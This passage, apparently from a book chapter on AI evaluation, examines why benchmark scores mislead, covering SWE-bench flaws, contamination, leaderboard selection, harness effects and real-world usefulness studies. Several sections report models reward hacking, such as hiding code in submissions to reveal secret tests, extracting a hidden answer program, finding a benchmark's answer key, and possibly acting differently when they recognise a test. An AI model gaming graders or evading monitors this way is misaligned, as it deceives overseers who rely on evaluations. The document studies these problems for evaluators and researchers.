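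With automatic graders, the developer can repair the environment. *Maco-RL* removed project histories and spare copies of the code, and restored the original test files before scoring. Repairing the tests is harder. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models rejected the correct solution. Adding such tests without checking them would stop incorrect solutions from passing but cause correct ones to fail.

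The Qwen team built an automated judge to find tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a developer who treats these as the hardest and most valuable tasks may be training on broken ones. Removing faulty tasks improved results on two coding benchmarks and left a third about the same. But the team found that repairing the environment was not enough, because models kept finding new sources of information as they improved.

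METR warns that using another model as a monitor, and subtracting reward whenever it finds an exploit, also rewards any exploit it misses. METR cites OpenAI research by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which training against cheating sometimes produced cheating that was harder to detect. METR would prefer developers to use the monitor to find the loophole and then fix the scoring program. This takes more work because someone has to understand each exploit, but the monitor stays useful because the model is never trained against it.

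The final remedy is to keep a measure in reserve, as recommended earlier. Here, that means a grader that training doesn't use. The *Deep Reinforcement Learning* textbook recommends fresh human judgements, deliberately difficult prompts and safety tests. Such checks are slow, and one method may not be enough. METR checked a set of runs by an older model in two ways, by reading the highest-scoring runs and by using an automated monitor. Both methods found the same two exploits, but the monitor alone found two more, and reading alone found another.

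The Qwen team's results show how much an independent check can change the verdict on a model. After the team added its task judge and a monitor of the model's actions, the share of tasks the model passed by exploiting them fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three benchmarks. The share it passed legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%, though this would include any exploit that nobody recognised. If both figures are shares of the same tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have kept the worse model.

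## Judging whether a benchmark score can be trusted

A developer can read a model's training runs and repair its grader, but a customer or regulator usually sees only the company's published score, perhaps with a paragraph on how the company ran the test. An outsider can still ask whether the tests were sound, whether the model had seen the answers, what the company left out, which harness it used and how the model passed. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports mentioned earlier, shows why these questions matter. It was the standard measure of a model's coding ability for about eighteen months.

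### Are the tests sound?

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. As in the training procedure described earlier, a repair has to pass hidden tests that the old code fails, and a second set of tests checks whether the repair breaks anything else. Some of these tests rejected correct repairs, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

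Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose quickly and then slowed, with the best result going only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the problems caused the slowdown. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them.

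| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow (they demand details the description never mentions) | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide (they check for features the description never requests) | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| All flaws | 59.4% | 82 |

In one problem with narrow tests, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report doesn't mention that name, so a correct repair that calls the function something else fails. In a problem with wide tests, the original programmer fixed three bugs in one pull request. The model receives the report for only one of them, but the tests check all three.

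The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 83.6%. The best models were already within three points of that previously unknown limit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where the research organisation publishes its own runs of the benchmark, had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. The page now carries the label "Flawed".

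The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are concentrated among those. This selection also made the audit poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, because a model will rarely fail a problem whose tests accept a bad repair.

### Had the model seen the answers?

*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark problems or answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench, because the bug reports and their fixes are public and many companies train on public code.

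OpenAI first noticed signs that benchmark material had leaked into training data when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company had judged almost impossible. One problem involves Django, a popular tool for building websites. The tests for this problem require a new option called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1, then predicted what the hidden tests would check.

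Passing a problem like this is a warning sign because skill helps so little. An excellent programmer who reads only the description cannot know which name the tests require. Suppose the 31 problems were among the 82 flawed ones, and a model without inside knowledge had a one in twenty chance of guessing what each required. It would solve about four of the 82 on average, and its chance of solving 31 would be negligible. The reviewers may have misjudged some problems, and a model can sometimes infer a name from the style of the surrounding code, but these explanations would have to cover many cases. Benchmark designers could plant a few impossible problems, leave them out of the score, and treat passes on them as a warning.

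The model's memory of Django was partly ordinary expertise. A person who knows the software's history well would also have an advantage, including in real work on Django. But this knowledge doesn't help a company that wants its own private code repaired, and the score doesn't separate knowledge of Django from the ability to work out a fix.

To see how widespread the issue was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. OpenAI then checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given away the answers. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's identification number alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the lines the fix had changed. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model remembered, so readers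 can't subtract the effect of memorization from the scores.

The unfair tests lower a score, and contamination raises it. A model that scores 80.9% might be able to fix more than 80.9% of fairly tested bugs, or it might be able to fix fewer and have memorized the fixes for the rest. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

### The replacement

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. By then the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two reviews. In one, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each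 task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true figure could be higher.

This audit did look for lenient tests. The engineers judged that an incomplete fix could pass the tests for 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents put the figure at 4.1%.

These numbers are a reason to doubt the 80.3% itself. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, but on either group's figures, passes amounting to 4% or 5% of the benchmark remain unexplained. The model may have guessed well on those tasks or memorized the fixes, or the reviewers may have been too quick to call the tasks broken.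 OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro as well, though it was rarer than in the older benchmark and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

OpenAI changed its mind about a benchmark five months after publicly endorsing it, so a recommendation from a well-informed company isn't enough to show that a test is sound. An audit that covers both passes and failures is better evidence. Without one, reading twenty passes and twenty failures will often reveal the worst problems.

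### What did the company leave out?

A sound test can still give a misleading score if a company ran it many times and published only the best result. The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models.

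*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good, and that each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points because the number of votes is limited. The highest of 27 such errors averages about 2 standard deviations, so the published version gains about 20 points from selection alone. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of head-to-head votes. That is a small advantage for users, but it can move a model up several places in the ranking.

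An error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Four other models ranked between them on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the error margins of the two copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that may keep the better of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which fits the calculation above. The best of 50 scores averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies an error of about 5 points per score. An error that small takes four times as many votes as an error of 10 points.

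As LMArena also argues, the gain fades as new visitors vote on the released model, but it fades gradually if the test votes still count. Half of it remains once the model has as many new votes as test votes. For any model chosen from more than ten candidates, the operators promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A stricter rule would discard the votes that the company used to choose the model.

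Singh and colleagues simulated far larger gains, but LMArena rightly objects that their size depended on a spread the researchers chose. The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was secret; LMArena published rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024. Both have a stake in the dispute, because several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site, and LMArena's standing depends on trust in its rankings.

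LMArena's best argument is that versions of a model usually differ in quality, and that helping a company find its best one is useful. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1059 and 1097, a gap probably too wide to be chance. But a company that selects on Arena votes selects for whatever the Arena's visitors like. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced 70% of a model's training examples with Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of requests similar to the Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena notes that an automatic judge scores ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

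In an early reply, the leaderboard's operators said that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison thought this missed the main point, because the policy rewards a company for submitting dozens of versions and hiding the rest. Singh and colleagues would allow perhaps three private versions at a time and publish every score. Until leaderboards adopt such rules, a reader has to ask the company how many versions it tried.

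### Which harness produced the score?

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, on the same day. The benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the aim by experimenting, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

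Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next, and summarises the earlier part of a long game so that it fits in the model's memory. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
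|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. At equal effort, changing the harness changes the score by 36 to 81 points, and with the Provider Adapter the effort setting hardly affects the score. The better scores were also cheaper, with the 99.9% costing about $19,000 and the 62.7% about $26,000.

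Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the cause, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. In long games, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to about a sixth.

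OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize now reports both sets. The Standard harness runs every company's model under the same bare conditions, so its scores are fairer for comparing models. The Provider Adapter is closer to how OpenAI's own products run the model, so its scores are more useful to people who will use those products. A company that plans to run Astra inside its own software can't rely on either score, because that software is a different harness from both.

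Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. OpenAI announced Astra's 99.9% score at launch, and many reports set it beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that the outlet had printed the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra improved on Sol by 55 points, not 92, which is still a very large gain.

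Smaller differences are common. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, models scored significantly higher on the same problems. Companies have also left out different problems that would not run on their machines, so one reported a score on 477 problems and another on 489. Epoch AI leaves out 16 and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points. If two models are two points apart and their makers ran the tests separately, differences in set-up could easily explain which one ranks higher.

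### Did the model solve the tasks?

A model that has learned in training to exploit graders may pass a benchmark task without doing it. If this happens often enough, the score depends mainly on how the evaluator counts such passes. METR (2026) had this problem when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted the hidden program that contained the expected answer.

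| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In an invented example, a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, completing 8 honestly, failing 6 and cheating on 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so any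 estimate of 71 or 270 hours extrapolates far beyond the longest task.

None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may underrate the model. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts seems neutral, but it left METR with no data at all on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and on the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models, and some of those other results came from OpenAI. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says that this review changed none of its conclusions.)

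The rate of cheating is itself a metric that developers will want to lower. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. If a later model cheats less, it may have become more honest or better at hiding its cheating. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell which.

### Did the model recognise the test?

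Some models can recognize that they are being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed its question came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and then found the answer key. On tests of ability, recognition matters mostly when it leads to a shortcut like this one or when a model underperforms on purpose. It is a greater threat to tests of safety and honesty, because a model could misbehave whenever it doesn't think it is being checked.

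*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three companies' families.

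These figures are less exact than they look. Which model wrote a real-use transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings, when it should have made no difference. Those transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues also measured what models can do when asked directly, not whether they think about the matter unprompted and act on it.

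Companies' own reports suggest that models often think about being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. Counting such remarks gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it, as Anthropic reports for Claude Mythos 5.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. But in experiments cited by Li and colleagues, researchers altered the internal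 signals that go with recognising a test, and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against covert misbehaviour reduced it but also made models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

These findings don't establish that models generally do well on safety tests only because they recognise them. Knecht's result is evidence against that, though what a model says about a test may not reliably show what it has recognised. Still, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish each safety test's result with a measure of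 how recognisable the test is.

### How well old test sets have held up

Two studies from 2019 found that benchmark scores were still informative even though machine-learning researchers had reused the same test sets for years to choose the best-scoring methods.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been competing on for almost ten years (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They followed the original procedures for collecting the images as closely as they could, then tested models from the whole period. Accuracy was lower on the new test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

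The order of the models barely changed, however, and the newest models lost the least accuracy. They should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting their methods to the old test images. On CIFAR-10, one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the best recent model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered almost the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest images they had collected.

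The finding is good news for someone choosing between models, who needs only their ranking, but not for someone checking whether a model meets a minimum accuracy. ImageNet accuracy fell by 11 percentage points or more on a new test set intended to match the original.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants can submit many entries and see their scores on a public part of the test data, while Kaggle uses a private part only once, for the final ranking. In most of the competitions scored by accuracy, the public and private scores agreed closely, and even among the leading entries they usually differed by less than one percentage point. The exceptions had unusual test data, such as a non-random split or a public part with only 90 examples.

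Much of this follows from the size of the test sets. The most popular of these competitions drew 35,247 entries and had about 249,000 public examples. If all the entries were independent and had a true accuracy of 50%, the luckiest would score only about 0.4 points above that. With 90 examples, the luckiest of just 1,000 such entries would score about 17 points above its true accuracy. SWE-bench Verified is between these two in size, with 500 problems. If 27 versions of a model all had a true score of 80%, the highest score among them would be three to four points above that by chance, which is more than half of the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%.

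The other conditions behind the 2019 results have also changed. Kaggle contestants never saw the test answers and learned about them only through one score per entry. The image models learned from a training set that came with the benchmark, whereas today's language models learn from a large part of the public web, which may contain the test and its solutions. A coding agent can also search for the published fix or interfere with the grader, while an image classifier could only label pictures. The two studies show that repeated selection on a large, hidden test does little damage to rankings, but that finding doesn't apply to a model that has trained on the answers or looked them up.

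A fresh test is still a good check on a published score. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, but this approach is slow and expensive, and private tasks make outside audits harder. By contrast, anyone can easily confirm the `get_annotation` problem because the bug report, tests and original fix are all public.

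## From a test score to useful work

A model can legitimately score well on a sound, uncontaminated benchmark and still be of little use to the people who work with it. Researchers have compared test scores with results in use for only a few kinds of work, and in nearly all of them the models were less useful than people would expect from the scores.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

One reason a good test score is not sufficient for deployment is that models with similar scores may have learned different things. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those models can behave very differently on data from other sources.

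Take an invented example. A company trains a model to flag urgent customer messages. Let x₁ be 1 if the customer has lost money and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the message is in capital letters. In the company's records, the customers who lost money happen to be exactly the ones who typed in capitals. The model computes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the records perfectly. They also get a perfect score on held-out messages, which contain the same coincidence. Then the company launches an app that converts every message to lower case. A model with w₁ = 1 keeps working, and a model with w₂ = 1 misses every urgent message.

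The model the company gets may depend on the *random seed*, a number that fixes details such as the model's starting parameters. D'Amour and colleagues varied only arbitrary choices of this kind in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. The held-out scores barely changed, but in every application the models differed on tests of specific behaviours.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar case where a shortcut raises the held-out score. One skin-cancer model relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink predicted cancer in the test images, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. When a procedure is underspecified, the company could have a model that scores just as well without the shortcut, but it can't identify that model from its test scores.

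D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check a required behaviour directly. The company could compare accuracy across groups of customers, or test the model on messages from a new source. It could also change a message in a way that shouldn't matter, such as putting it in lower case, and see whether the model's output changes. The lower-case test would have exposed the bad model immediately, but only if someone had thought to run it.

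These experiments predate today's language models, which learn from far more varied data, but coding benchmarks have a similar weakness. Many repairs can pass the same tests, and the tests don't show which ones another programmer could maintain.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

In March 2026, METR published a study of how much this matters on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written PRs and said whether they would merge each one. The PRs came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written PRs that their projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them who had written each one.

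The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human PRs, so some rejections reflect differences of opinion or the artificial setting. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Out of every 100 attempts by the models, about 56 passed the benchmark's tests and the maintainers accepted about 21. Dividing 21 by 0.68 gives 31, so maintainers would merge an estimated 31 of the 56 passing PRs under ordinary conditions and reject the other 25. METR puts the gap at 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, and concludes that roughly half of the passing PRs would not be merged.

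The adjustment relies on just 47 PRs, and METR's standard error doesn't include the uncertainty from this small sample. The true acceptance rate for human PRs could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so the gap could be anywhere from about 17 to 30 points, which is still large.

In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul objects that good code style is a matter of the maintainer's opinion. However, the maintainers applied the same opinions to the human PRs, so the adjustment should remove much of that effect. METR also tried a more generous standard, counting a PR as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still only about half their scores on the automatic tests.

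Maintainers rejected some PRs for wordy code that ignored the project's conventions, and others for breaking unrelated code or failing to fix the reported bug. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more PRs that passed the tests without fixing the bug. More of Claude Opus 4's rejected PRs had poor code quality as their only fault, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that.

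METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a PR after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally run. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet.

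METR assumed that maintainers would reject any PR that failed the benchmark's tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing PRs covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a repair for only one problem (3.7%). OpenAI's audit found flaws in a much larger share of the problems it examined (59.4%), but those were all problems that a strong model had often failed. METR's 31 PRs came from a pilot and a later check, and included failures on ordinary problems, where a failed repair is usually just wrong. METR would also miss an unfair test if its sample contained no correct repair that the test rejected.

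The two results are compatible even if we ignore these differences. METR's one case in 27 (3.7%) is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%, and the flawed problems that OpenAI found make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. METR also didn't choose its 31 PRs at random, so its 3.7% is a poor estimate for the benchmark.

### No fixed exchange rate

METR's estimates of each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, suggest that no single discount would correct the published scores for every model. One discount would work if maintainers had accepted the same proportion of each model's passing PRs.

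| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The test-based horizon is twice the maintainers' figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 20 times for GPT-5. The models' ranking changes less than the absolute figures do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is first in both columns, although GPT-5 drops from second to joint last. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's problems vary little in length, and METR considers only the large overall difference reliable.

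We can still learn something about progress from the scores, since the maintainers also preferred the newer models' work overall. METR estimates that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so we can't tell whether the gap between scores and acceptance was widening.

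A merge doesn't prove that the code is good either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged PRs by AI agents and compared them with human PRs in the same projects. The odds that a merged PR later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. At the time of the merge, the PRs that would need fixing looked almost the same as the others. (The same agent wrote about 70% of the fixes.)

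*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at merged pull requests (PRs) in which agents claimed to have made software faster. Of 30 that the researchers measured, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the PR's tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown the maintainers whether the change worked.

### When experienced developers use the tools

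A code review still doesn't measure whether AI saves anyone time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Fixing the tasks beforehand avoided the problems of measuring output by counting pull requests or lines of code.

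Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had shortened them by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. But the developers in the trial knew their code extremely well and their projects had strict standards, so AI had less to offer them than it might offer a newcomer. Becker and colleagues say that the result doesn't extend to other settings or to later models. The developers' mistaken estimates matter just as much to a company that plans to judge a tool by asking its staff whether they feel faster.

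A follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR calls these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. If, for example, AI saved 4% of the time on tasks developers submitted and 60% on tasks they held back, and the held-back tasks were a third of their work, the study would measure a saving of 4% when the true figure was about 23%.

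The measured time savings are more likely to be too low than too high. METR believes developers in early 2026 were faster with AI than a year before, but it regards its data as very weak evidence of how much faster. Some developers also ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

### When the public asks for medical advice

Unlike the developers, who could judge the code they received, members of the public who ask about their symptoms usually can't judge the answers, and they may not know what to tell the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command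 R+). The rest used their usual methods, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, so they could see where correct answers got lost.

| Stage | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 95% on average |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | less than 34.5% |

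The first loss occurred because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss occurred because people didn't pick out the right suggestion. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which about a third were correct, and participants did little better than chance at choosing among them. People without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who had one. The groups didn't differ significantly on what to do next.

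Standard tests would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. On some scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly. Using a second language model to play the patient didn't predict the results much better. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard. A developer who tests a support assistant with simulated customers should therefore compare the results with those from real customers.

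The trial took place in autumn 2024, and its participants weren't ill. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but checking this would take another trial with people, because the models in this one already had high exam scores and the participants still failed.

### When novices work in a laboratory

Researchers who study the risks of AI want to know whether a model would help an untrained person do something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Over eight weeks, half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models without the usual safety filters.

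Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The language-model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

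The benefit looks much larger on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but both had novices using the models. Difficulty in using a chatbot therefore can't fully explain the weak laboratory result. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, and participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials.

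A company that treated the computer-based result as a measure of danger would probably have overestimated what novices could do with models from mid-2025. Lowering estimates for later models by the same amount would be unwise, because Hong and colleagues' range doesn't rule out a considerable effect even for the models they tested.

### When no grader exists

For some work, nobody can write an automatic test. AI agents do well on research tasks with a fixed metric to improve, such as the speed of training a small model, but much research consists of deciding what to try and recognising when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and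 extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because ordinary peer review is a noisy metric. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the acceptances, much as companies did with private model versions on Chatbot Arena.

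The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question on this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the study's authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned those ideas too early and spent the remaining time qualifying weaker findings. An AI reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

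The researchers found no significant reward hacking. The agents abandoned attractive claims when their experiments failed to support them, so the papers were not poor because the agents were gaming a score. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness produced most of the same failures.

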